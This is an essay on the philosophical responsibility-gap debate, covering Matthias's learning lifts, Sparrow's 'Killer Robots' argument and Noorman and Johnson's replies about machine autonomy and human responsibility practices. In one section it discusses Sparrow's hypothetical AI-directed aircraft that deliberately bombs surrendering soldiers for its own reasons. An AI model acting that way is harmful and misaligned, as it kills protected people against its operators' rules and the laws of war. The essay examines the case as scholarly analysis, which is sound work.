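# Merel Noorman's reply to the responsibility-gap arguments of Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow

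## 2004 and 2007: why Matthias and Sparrow thought no one could be held responsible

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep learning while in use. Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related but distinct argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Merel Noorman disputed both arguments in papers published between 2009 and 2014, some of them written with the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson. Noorman and Johnson argued that such a gap would result from human decisions about which machines to deploy and how to assign responsibility for them, not from the technology itself.

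### What holding someone responsible requires

To hold a person morally responsible for an outcome is to treat her as a proper target of blame or praise for it. Philosophers disagree about when this is appropriate, but Noorman's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider what her action might lead to. And she must have been free to act otherwise. These conditions correspond to the ordinary practice of excusing someone who could not have prevented an accident, could not have foreseen it, or acted under compulsion.

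Matthias lists much the same conditions. A responsible agent knows the particular facts surrounding the action, can freely form a decision, and can select among suitable alternatives. He groups these conditions under control, a notion he takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The resulting principle, the control requirement, is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Both Matthias and Sparrow rely on it as a premise. People often blame those who had no control, and the principle implies that this is unfair.

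Matthias treats what a person must know to be responsible as part of the question of control. Without comment, he assumes that a manufacturer who cannot predict what a machine will do cannot control it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats knowledge as a separate question that does not reduce to control or free will. The distinction matters because a manufacturer may know that a machine will sometimes go wrong without knowing when or how.

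Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, points out that those who believe in the gap use "responsibility" narrowly, to mean the moral responsibility of individuals, after the event, for a particular outcome. A designer's duty to test a product before selling it is a different kind of responsibility, and can exist whether or not there is a gap. Matthias uses the word somewhat more widely, treating moral responsibility and legal liability together except where the difference matters.

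### Matthias on machines that learn in use

Matthias starts from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual sets the boundary by describing how the machine will behave in normal use, which lets the operator handle it predictably and according to her own decisions. This transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a person who burns the house down while using one properly is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

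Sometimes neither of them has control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is to blame, so society bears the cost through taxation or insurance, as it does with other accidents. Matthias finds nothing wrong with this outcome. He therefore has to explain why it is a problem if no one is responsible for what a learning machine does, when this is already acceptable for some other accidents.

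Matthias calls a machine a learning automaton if it changes its own rules of behaviour while in use. No manual can specify what such a machine will do, because its behaviour is not yet settled when it leaves the factory. Manufacturers used to pass control to operators through the manual, but with these machines neither has that control. Given the control requirement, it would be unfair to blame either of them. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Unlike in the sandstorm case, the harm is a regular product of the design, because a machine that learns by trial and error will make errors in the normal course of its work.

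In much of the article, Matthias describes how programmers gradually lost control. In a conventional language such as C, the programmer writes every statement herself. She can explain how the program works, an observer can check her explanation, and any mistake is her own and can in principle be found and fixed. She has slightly less control over an expert system, which derives conclusions from a store of written facts and rules, because the system searches for its own deductions and she may not know what path the search takes. Matthias does not regard this as a serious loss, since the programmer can still read the stored rules and correct them.

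Artificial neural networks have no explicit rules. A network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, which training on examples gradually changes, and it contains no list of what it has learned. The programmer can feed in test patterns and observe the output, but she cannot look up what the network has stored or, more importantly in Matthias's view, what it has failed to store.

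In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself based on the results, which also removes the separation between training and use. Test patterns give only limited assurance because the system keeps changing. The designer also has to deliberately permit errors, because the system cannot find better actions without trying some worse ones.

Genetic programming reduces the programmer's control further. It imitates evolution by varying and recombining candidate programs and keeping the successful ones, and its end product is itself a program. The designer of a neural network chooses its architecture and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. On Matthias's account, genetic programming removes even this minimal control, because a layer of machine-written code comes between the programmer and the product. Autonomous agents, whether search programs or mobile robots, add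 physical or virtual distance, so their creator may learn of a fault only long after it occurs. By this stage the programmer has changed from a coder into a creator of "software organisms", and part of her control has passed to the machine's surroundings, meaning the people and situations from which it learns.

Matthias illustrates the argument with a ninety-floor office tower whose sixteen lifts are controlled by learning software that tries to keep waiting times short. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and should stop doing so when the conference ends. It can do this only by learning in the building itself. Suppose an adaptive lift leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, at considerable financial cost.

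The manufacturer can argue in its defence that the lift had altered the parameters of its own program to suit the traffic in the building, so no one at the factory could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. A mathematical proof that the algorithm will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time does not weaken this defence, because the proof allows for mistakes along the way. Matthias notes that even if 97 per cent of lifts ran within 1 per cent of their best performance, that would not rule out a given error or help settle who is responsible for it. He does not discuss the operator of the building separately, but his general argument applies because the operator had no manual from which to foresee the wait.

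In a footnote to the example, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the operating manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to choose. The distinction is fair, but it limits what the example can establish, because someone may be responsible for putting a machine with unpredictable waits into the building even if no one is responsible for the half-hour wait itself.

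Matthias gives two further examples with more serious consequences. One is a program that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms in exchange, and these can harm patients financially and emotionally. Matthias rejects the solution of having a doctor check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places where no doctor is available. He adds in a note that society as a whole decides to use such a risky technology, on the assumption that the benefits outweigh the risks. The other example is an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, but does not answer.

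Matthias says we must either do without machines of this kind or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge. He calls doing without them "not a realistic option". Human supervision fails where the machine has better information than the supervisor, as with radar-based flight control, or where it must handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, as in a nuclear power plant. Simple programs that people can fully verify cannot manage planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and Matthias thinks that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. His dilemma depends on this claim about public preferences, but he gives no evidence for it beyond the examples.

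Matthias ends by calling for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation, so that people are not blamed for the actions of machines they could not sufficiently control. He does not say what the new practice or law should contain, and he does not suggest blaming the machine. He attributes erroneous behaviour to the machine rather than to its designer or operator, but explains that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. He leaves aside whether machines are really intelligent.

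### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* neither uses the phrase "responsibility gap" nor cites Matthias, although Oimann describes Sparrow as having applied Matthias's term to weapons. Sparrow starts instead from the ethics of war. He discusses autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. When he wrote, the United States Army's Future Combat Systems project aimed to have what he calls a robot army ready for deployment by 2012. The US Air Force was developing a munition that would search 33 square miles, identify its own targets and choose among three warhead configurations.

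Sparrow is concerned with future weapons that would act on reasons, form and revise something like beliefs, and learn from experience. A missile that finds its own way to a target may also be called "autonomous", but he thinks it raises no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He leaves open whether anyone will build the more advanced kind. He argues only that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it seems to hold its designers or commanders responsible for what it does.

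Sparrow takes his moral premise from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in war. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. His main reason is respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds that the rules of war depend on there being people who can be held responsible. The requirement to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets has little force if no one answers for breaking it, and war crimes trials would have no one to try. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he rules out any weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes.

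Sparrow's central case is an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signaled that they wish to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the aircraft's orders. It had reasons for the attack, though none that could justify it. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too burdensome, or the bombing would frighten other troops. These reasons need not be thoughts inside the machine, and might instead be an observer's description of a calculation that gives weight to preserving friendly forces and damaging enemy morale. A human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

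One reply is that a human should approve every use of lethal force, and an Army program manager assured Sparrow that this would happen. Sparrow agrees that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that it would last. Air combat may come to require decisions faster than people can make them, an enemy can attack the communication links that supervision depends on, and once one country fields weapons that operate without supervision, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Human approval also doesn't fully settle who is responsible, because a pilot who approves an attack may be relying on an AI system to identify the target. Sparrow therefore considers who could be held responsible if no human approved the strike.

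Sparrow first considers the programmers. He thinks it fair to blame them if the bombing resulted from their negligence, but it could also happen without any negligence. If the makers warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway assume the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns from its experience and surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and this is part of what makes it autonomous. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

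Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for any deaths that result. Sparrow concedes that autonomous weapons may be similar enough to artillery if their autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, but he thinks it amounts to more. Military planners regard smart weapons as more reliable than ordinary ones, and autonomous weapons are distinctive because they can choose their own targets. Orders influence those choices but do not determine them, so at some point it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible for deaths that result from the weapon's choices.

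The argument depends most on this step, and Sparrow does not fully explain it. He needs to show that the weapon could have attacked something else in a stronger sense than a shell could have landed elsewhere. He admits that the nature of this "could" remains "somewhat mysterious", because a proper account would require a theory of free will. A reader who thinks the weapon differs from the shell only in complexity will find little here to rule out holding the officer responsible.

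The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means regarding punishment or reward as appropriate, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing them. It is easy to imagine docking a robot's wages, or restraining, damaging or destroying it, but these would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as the death of a human soldier. Armies would then lose one of their main reasons for building it, which is to fight without risking soldiers' lives. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this standard but does not try to prove it, because he needs to show only that no existing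 or planned weapon comes close.

Sparrow has to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being able to bear any itself. He suggests that child soldiers are already in this position. They make a wide range of their own decisions, and the adults who order them into action do not fully control them. Yet they do not understand the moral dimensions of what they do well enough for punishment to be appropriate. The problem does not depend on their being unreliable, since sending a child assassin may be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. Sparrow concludes that a category exists between mere instruments, whose users are responsible for their effects, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. He expects autonomous weapons to enter this category and stay there for the foreseeable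 future.

The comparison with child soldiers makes this middle region believable, but it could also lead to a different judgment from Sparrow's. Many people would say that a commander who sends children to fight is responsible for what they do, especially because they are children. Sparrow accepts that in practice people try to place every agent clearly on one side or the other, but he finds this unconvincing in the case of children. For weapons, he sees only one workable option, holding the officer who orders their use responsible, and he thinks this risks punishing officers for things they could not control. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical, because it would be unfair either to the people they may kill, if no one answers for the deaths, or to the officer, if the officer must answer for them.

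### Where the two arguments differ

Matthias and Sparrow both base their views of whom it is fair to blame on what people can control. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon classify Sparrow among those who think responsibility depends on an agent's capacities, whatever the prevailing customs of praise and blame. Matthias's use of the control requirement fits the same description. But Matthias thinks people lose control because the machine learns, and that being unable to predict or avert a specific act is enough to excuse the manufacturer. Sparrow thinks unpredictability is not enough, and that a gap arises only if the machine really chooses its own targets and no one can punish it. By his standard, the adaptive lift would probably be closer to the artillery shell than to the child soldier, and whoever put it into service could be held responsible for the executive's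 missed meeting.

Matthias and Sparrow also recommend different responses. Matthias accepts that learning machines will spread and thinks morality and law should adjust to them. Sparrow would keep the moral requirement that someone can be held responsible, and have armies give up autonomous weapons.

In a footnote, Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a certain type of lift, but he sets the point aside because there may be no safer lift to sell. Sparrow also grants in a footnote that other people may share responsibility for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts, but he sets this aside because he thinks the agent remains the author of its own actions.

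## 2009 to 2014: what "autonomous" means when it is said of a machine

Matthias and Sparrow both attribute the loss of human responsibility to the growing independence of machines. Noorman's earliest objection is to how people describe that independence. Her doctoral dissertation at Maastricht, *Mind the gap* (2009), critiques the analogies between humans and technology in discussions of artificial agents, meaning software and robots that carry out tasks for people.

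Noorman later cited the dissertation for two points in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. One is that "autonomy" means different things in philosophy and computer science. Moral autonomy, the philosophers' sense, is close to free will. A person is answerable for what she does because she acts on her own thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour. Computer scientists tend to mean machine autonomy, the ability of a robot or program to perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without a human in the loop. A probe that maps the seabed for a month without contact has a lot of machine autonomy, but that is no reason to think it has ends of its own.

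In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that artificial agents could be morally accountable without being morally responsible. They compared these agents to dogs, which people correct or punish without holding them responsible, and suggested modifying or deleting agents that behave badly. Johnson objected in 2006 that treating computers as independent moral agents disconnects them from the people who create, deploy and use them. Noorman adds that doing so also postpones the question of who must account for the conditions under which the agents operate. Deleting a faulty program doesn't settle who should answer for the decision to use it.

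In work from the same period, Noorman treats autonomy as a notion whose meaning and limits depend on the context of its use. She thinks that if people come to regard machines as their equals in autonomy, normative choices will be the reason, and that more intelligent machines would not make this inevitable.

### Opening the black box

Noorman and Johnson applied these ideas to autonomous military robots in a 2014 article. They argue that writers on the subject use "autonomy" as a metaphor, and that the robot's autonomy therefore often becomes a black box that people reason about without examining how it works. A reader who knows the word from human life may assume that an autonomous robot decides things much as a person does. Noorman and Johnson propose to look instead at how robot designers and developers understand autonomy and how they "make" it. They conclude that this significantly changes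 the questions about responsibility.

One definition they cite comes from a 2012 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. It defines autonomy as a capability that allows a particular action of a system to be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. On this definition, autonomy belongs to particular actions, not to the machine as a whole, and someone has programmed the boundaries. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) makes a similar point about weapons by comparing autonomy with the "bounded rationality" of human beings, who always reason within limits.

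Johnson and Noorman describe the engineers' usage in more detail in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine printed in 2014. The third of their four recommendations is that claims about the autonomy of artificial agents should be specific and explicit. Some computer scientists, they write, use the word for high-level automation, in which a machine carries out more of a task without human intervention. Others use it for the ability to navigate using an internal model of the surroundings. Still others mean only that a machine responds to its environment by taking input from sensors and reacting as its programmers intended, a sense in which a thermostat would arguably be autonomous.

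Other writers use these terms differently. Marra and McNeil's *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), a law review article that Noorman and Johnson cite, distinguishes autonomy from automation partly by how often an operator has to interact with the machine and how much uncertainty in its environment the machine can tolerate. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, a 2015 essay in War on the Rocks, groups "autonomous, or automated" functions together and notes that many vehicles with a human on board have them. One such function takes control of a military aircraft when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. The machine briefly overrides the pilot, but few people would conclude that this makes it a moral agent or that the pilot is no longer responsible as one.

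Johnson and Noorman accept that the engineering senses are useful in their place. Computer scientists use them to explain how a new technology would work and to set themselves a goal. The problem arises when someone draws a conclusion from a claim about machine autonomy that only moral autonomy would support. The *Recommendations* identify two such conclusions: that the machine can itself be responsible, and that people are less responsible for what it does. Developers may also have an incentive to exaggerate when they present their work to funders and the public. Even a claim that isn't exaggerated can be too vague to use. An "autonomous car" may have no driver at all or may only be able to park itself, and a legislator would need different rules for each.

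### The aircraft and its operator

Johnson and Noorman consider an unmanned aircraft that can take off, land and fly between waypoints without human intervention. Its makers can truthfully call it autonomous under "normal conditions", but when conditions are irregular an operator may still have to monitor its performance. To do so, the operator must be continuously aware of the aircraft's status and able to understand it. An autonomous aircraft of this kind therefore still has an operator, who must be in a position to exercise responsibility.

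If the aircraft in this example is described only as "autonomous", people naturally ask whether anyone can be responsible for what it does. Once the description includes the division of work, an investigator can ask who decided which conditions count as normal, whether the displays showed the operator what she needed to see, and whether anyone had trained her to step in. These questions can be answered, and the answers usually identify people who were responsible. In *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (2014), an article for the US Army journal Military Review, Johnson and Noorman concede that at first glance it may seem that humans should not be held responsible for what autonomous robots do. They respond by treating autonomy as "high-end automation" and basing responsibility on how tasks are distributed.

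However, the operator can be relied on only if the system lets her follow what the aircraft is doing, and a real system may not. Noorman's encyclopedia entry describes a case from 1988, when the missile cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a defensive system that could automatically track and target missiles and aircraft. An officer on one of two other warships nearby recalled that they called the Vincennes "Robocruiser". Both of those ships had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but they did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because their captains assumed that such a sophisticated system must be giving it information they lacked.

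People were present throughout, and some of them had the right answer, but they lacked a good sense of when to distrust the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats relying on automated systems too much or too little as a general problem. Matthias had argued that supervision fails when the machine has better information than the supervisor. The captains only believed that it did, and this was enough to stop them from intervening. An operator in their position may have formal authority over a system but little effective control, and under the control requirement it could then be unfair to blame her. Looking inside the black box would reveal this lack of control, but it would not by itself give us someone else to blame.

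### Whether the argument reaches Matthias and Sparrow

Noorman and Johnson mostly exempt Matthias from the charge of treating autonomy as a black box. They acknowledge in a note that he specifies several kinds of programming that count as autonomous. He could make his argument without the word "autonomous", because it rests on the loss of control.

The idea of programmed boundaries only partly answers Matthias. Suppose the designers of his adaptive lift have made sure that it can never move with its doors open. They control that, and they are answerable if it happens. But the executive's half-hour wait falls within the boundaries. The designers controlled only the range of things the lift might do, so showing that they are responsible for the wait requires a further argument.

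Sparrow is more vulnerable to this objection than Matthias, because his argument depends on a weapon being autonomous in a morally relevant sense. But his claim is only about weapons that really choose their own targets, and he allowed that simpler ones may be like artillery. Facts about how present aircraft take off and land show at most that such weapons don't exist yet, which doesn't refute his claim.

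The metaphor seems to affect one step in Sparrow's reasoning. He is describing machine autonomy when he writes that surveillance drones and robot submersibles show more autonomy than smart munitions because they have to handle a wider variety of tasks in more challenging environments. He also argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it seems to hold its designers or commanders responsible. If both statements refer to the same scale, every improvement in navigation makes the commander a little less responsible, which is the inference that Johnson and Noorman call unjustified. Otherwise, Sparrow needs to explain what a machine must have, beyond skill at more tasks, before its commander is excused.

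Sparrow's best argument here is the comparison with child soldiers. Johnson and Noorman's contrast between machine autonomy and moral autonomy doesn't rule out something in between. But children are in the middle because they have desires and purposes of their own and only a partial understanding of right and wrong. It isn't obvious that giving a machine more tasks and harder environments would ever bring it to the same position. Sparrow needs some reason to think it could, and Johnson and Noorman are right that the word "autonomous" doesn't provide one.

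They also complain that futuristic visions of artificial agents are misleading, a complaint others still make. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that fears of superintelligent systems turning against their creators distract from more immediate dangers, as does the belief that faster processing and better data can turn war into an optimisation problem. Sparrow's aircraft never turns against its own side, so his case is different. Someone who doubts that such an aircraft is coming soon can still ask who would be responsible for what it does.

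### What weapons could do then and can do now

In 2014 the newest unmanned aircraft could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier on their own. Johnson and Noorman wrote that this was "very far off" from the autonomy the media predicted, and quite different from independently making targeting decisions in active combat. "Very far off" compares two kinds of autonomy and is not a forecast, but it suggests that independent targeting was well beyond the machines of the day.

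That was a reasonable description of those aircraft, but some older weapons already had more independence. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy*, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have had fully autonomous modes for decades. If a system in such a mode selects and attacks incoming targets without a human decision on each one, it is an autonomous weapon system in the ordinary sense. Yet two years after Johnson and Noorman, Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that lethal autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today". These claims seem to conflict largely because the writers define autonomous weapons differently, so Johnson and Noorman's advice to specify the term applies to experts as well as journalists.

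By January 2025 militaries were increasingly using AI to support decisions and in combat operations, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The brief describes AI as working with personnel rather than replacing them, and calls the result "distributed agency", with people and machines both contributing in proportions that vary between practices. Johnson and Noorman described their unmanned aircraft in a similar way. But the brief describes military practice in general, and its account does not rule out some weapons attacking without human approval in some circumstances.

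Sparrow's prediction that armed forces would come under pressure to remove the human has held up well. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, attributes the drive towards autonomy partly to an arms race with rival powers, the need for systems that keep working under cyberattack, and the speed of combat, which may leave people no time to stay meaningfully involved in decisions to kill. Sparrow gave much the same reasons in 2007. The essay adds that current development is not aimed at armies of robots operating without any human partnership or control.

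The weapon in Sparrow's argument acts on reasons and revises its beliefs, but an air defence system can attack on its own without doing either. A crew can also choose to switch on the system's autonomous mode, and that choice looks more like an officer's order to fire artillery than like sending a child into battle. The Armed Forces Journal piece reports that both Patriot and Aegis have been involved in attacks on friendly forces or civilians, and that this may have happened partly because people did not understand what the automation could and could not do.

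## 2013 and 2014: the gap as a result of human decisions

An exact description of what a machine does without human help still leaves open who should be held responsible for it. Noorman addressed this question for military robots in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), which appeared in print in 2014. She argues that continuing negotiations among those involved determine whether, and to what extent, people count as responsible for a robot's behaviour. They negotiate over what the technology should do and what it means, how to interpret responsibility, and how best to assign it.

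Noorman's thesis is hard to dispute as a description of how people come to hold one another responsible. Matthias had no need to dispute it, because he was asking when it is fair to hold someone responsible. The thesis answers him only if we add the claim, which Noorman and Johnson made in 2014, that a responsibility gap can open only if people let it.

### Responsibility practices

Johnson and Noorman use the term "responsibility practices" for a community's settled ways of assigning responsibility, interpreting it and judging whether people have lived up to it. Some practices concern duties still to be carried out. A newly hired engineer learns her duties from managers, manuals and codes of ethics, picks up other expectations from colleagues, and accepts them all by taking the job. Other practices concern what has already happened. If she neglects a duty, a colleague may speak to her about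 it or a superior may raise it at her annual evaluation. After a failure as prominent as the Challenger disaster, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. Such blame depends on the earlier assignment of duties, since it makes little sense to reprimand an engineer for not doing something nobody expected her to do.

The last of the four recommendations in Johnson and Noorman's joint paper is to think about responsibility in terms of such practices. They write that conventional moral notions connect an individual's actions and capacities with an outcome and ignore what the technology contributes. A person working with a complex machine may lack full control over the result and only partly understand where her action will lead. Matthias inferred a responsibility gap from much the same facts. Johnson and Noorman infer only that finding out who is responsible can be daunting,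 for instance when a drone kills an innocent person, and they deny that this difficulty means no one is responsible.

In *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, a shorter paper from the same year, Johnson and Noorman give the example of soldiers who press the buttons that deploy drones. A soldier has orders about when to press the button and when not to. Training, military culture and seeing what happens to others who fail all reinforce those orders. The room and the equipment can make the duty easier or harder to carry out. All of this contributes to the soldier's understanding of what he is responsible for, and other people arranged most of it beforehand.

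Practices can also be unsettled. When a search engine's bot returns pornography in response to an innocent query, some people blame the person who typed it, and others blame the designers or the owners of the websites. New technologies often unsettle stable practices. Noorman's 2013 paper explores how unmanned aircraft did so, particularly within the US armed forces. The *Recommendations* cite that paper when describing how pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the military adopted new procedures and protocols. People inside and outside the military then had to negotiate new ways of assigning responsibility. In 2014 Johnson and Noorman thought the United States was still working out its norms, policies and laws for these aircraft.

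The drone case is good evidence that people change responsibility arrangements as technology changes. It is weaker evidence about learning automata, because Matthias asked what to do when no one has enough control. The drones still had pilots, so the armed forces were redistributing responsibility among people who each controlled some part of what happened.

### The reply to Matthias

Johnson and Noorman address Matthias by name. They accept his technical premise that people will be unable to directly control a learning agent or fully predict what it will do in specific circumstances, but they object to his presenting the gap as the inevitable outcome of complex technology. They argue that people will still understand, at some level, how such an agent works, and will decide whether it is reliable and safe enough for its task. If people release agents for which no one can fairly be responsible,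 they will have made two choices: to rely on certain learning algorithms, and to manage without practices that make the human decision makers responsible.

Johnson (2014) explains in her own article, *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, that a gap would require two separate choices. People would have to create, release and accept machines that no one understands or controls, and they would also have to accept an arrangement in which nobody answers for those machines. Making the first choice does not commit them to the second. As a precedent, Johnson mentions strict liability, under which a company can be liable for harm it could not control. It settles who pays, but not whether the company deserves blame.

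The two joint papers word the second choice slightly differently. In the *Principles*, people would "abandon" practices that hold humans responsible, which suggests that adequate practices already exist. Matthias denies this, because he thinks an operating manual cannot transfer responsibility for a machine that learns in use. If he is right, a gap can open without anyone abandoning anything, simply because nobody replaces the manual. The *Recommendations* refer to doing without such practices, which allows for this possibility and makes the reply stronger.

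Johnson and Noorman begin their four recommendations with the principle that responsibility for the behaviour of artificial agents "resides with human beings". They want people to recognise this publicly and let it guide development. They mean it as an answer both to the prediction that machines for which no one can be responsible will inevitably arrive and to the proposal that machines could be responsible themselves. But they treat the principle as a commitment and offer little argument for it. The *Principles* paper starts from the view that people hold other people responsible for what machines do, and that this should never change. A reader who shares Matthias's worry will want to know why that is fair when nobody could have foreseen the machine's action. Johnson's own article gives the practical reason that keeping humans responsible puts pressure on developers to make their devices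 safe and reliable. This is a good reason to have the practice, but it doesn't show that a particular developer deserves blame for a particular accident.

To illustrate the principle, Johnson and Noorman quote two computer scientists, Mamdani and Pitt, who wrote in 2000 about software that acts for an owner. Mamdani and Pitt thought that the owner need not approve every action, but should assume responsibility for "all possible behavior" of the agent while it acts on her behalf. Matthias also thinks that the operator of an ordinary machine signals that she accepts responsibility by using it as its maker specified. But she accepts responsibility only for behaviour within the specification, because her control extends no further. Matthias would therefore object to having the owner accept responsibility for behaviour that no one has specified, as Mamdani and Pitt propose.

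### More people than the maker and the operator

Matthias argues by elimination that nobody is responsible, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator has control. This argument requires a complete list of candidates, and the first of the *Recommendations* in effect lengthens that list. Johnson and Noorman ask readers to understand an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, meaning devices together with the people, rules and organisations that make them work. An internet bot does nothing without the network, the staff who maintain it and the users who receive its results. An autonomous car depends on roads, traffic law and the people who decide when it is safe enough to sell.

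Their fullest example is a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver telemedicine. Its developers must make sure that it meets its technical specifications and endangers no one, and its operators must use it as intended. Matthias's account covers both groups. But engineers on the design team must also make sure that someone tests the robot adequately. The hospital must train the people who operate and maintain it, and whoever buys it must check that it won't conflict with the hospital's other procedures. If the robot runs into a patient, an investigator can ask whether each of these people did what they should have.

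This longer list improves on Matthias's, but it doesn't defeat his argument by itself. Although the purchasing manager controlled the purchase, she could no more have predicted the collision than the programmer could. The list helps Johnson and Noorman only if responsibility for buying, testing or licensing a machine can extend to the harm it later does.

Their second recommendation is to address responsibility while a technology is still in the early stages of development, since later may be too late. Developers tend to focus at first on whether the technology will work. Engineers had been developing unmanned aircraft for more than fifty years before the debate about responsibility gained momentum. Google's street tests of its autonomous car started a debate about liability law in California and Nevada, but by then its developers had already made many decisions about how the car should behave.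 Such decisions can rule out ways of assigning responsibility that people might later prefer. For example, if designers leave out a device that records how a vehicle operates, investigators may never be able to reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable for it.

The second recommendation also qualifies the claim that a gap would result from human decisions. Johnson and Noorman warn that developers may assume someone has a responsibility, or give the matter only cursory attention during testing, without explicitly assigning it. A gap that arose this way would be a human failure, but nobody would have decided to create it. The word "decision" suggests that someone weighed the options, which may not have happened for many machines.

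### Who answers for the half-hour wait

Johnson and Noorman do not discuss Matthias's adaptive lift, but their reply can be applied to it. Someone chose learning software for the building over a conventional control system, presumably to shorten the average wait. That person either tested it or relied on the manufacturer's tests, and accepted some level of performance as good enough. Someone could also have limited the software's experimentation, for example with a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The owner and the manufacturer could have agreed in the sales contract which of them would handle complaints and compensate people for serious delays, in which case the executive knows whom to approach. If they left this out, he has no one to approach because of that omission, and changing the learning algorithm would not fix it.

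Matthias anticipated part of this answer when he rejected performance statistics as a way to settle who is responsible for a given error. His objection is awkward for Johnson and Noorman, who write that the major concerns about learning agents will be reliability and safety. A good safety record may justify installing the lift, but it doesn't show who is responsible for the executive's missed meeting.

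Matthias is right that a statistic alone doesn't settle who is responsible, but it does show what the buyer knew. In his example, about three lifts in a hundred run more than 1 per cent below their best. An owner who relies on that figure can't know which lift will fail whom, or when, but she has knowingly accepted some bad service in exchange for shorter waits overall. If she has also undertaken to answer for the bad service, she is responsible for the half-hour wait in at least the sense that she owes the executive an explanation and perhaps compensation.

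Johnson thinks the responsibility at issue in this debate is accountability, which she describes, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which might be the public, a court or the tenants of a building, can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Because many people contribute to a modern technology, several of them may be accountable for different parts of it. After an accident, the forum can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them.

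In Matthias's cases, the answer to all four questions may be yes. In one, a vehicle on Mars learns which terrain is difficult by storing video images of the ground it has crossed, and then falls into a hole. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted partly on experience it had gathered since landing. Even after everyone has given an account, the forum has nobody to blame.

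The result depends on what we mean by responsibility, and Matthias mentions two possible meanings at the start of his article. Judging someone responsible may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others can rightly resent, censure or praise her. The building's owner can be responsible in the first sense if people arrange for her to be, because she can explain why she chose the lift and what risks she accepted. Johnson and Noorman convincingly answer anyone who thinks learning machines make this impossible, but they have not shown that someone will always be a fair target of resentment for the wait itself.

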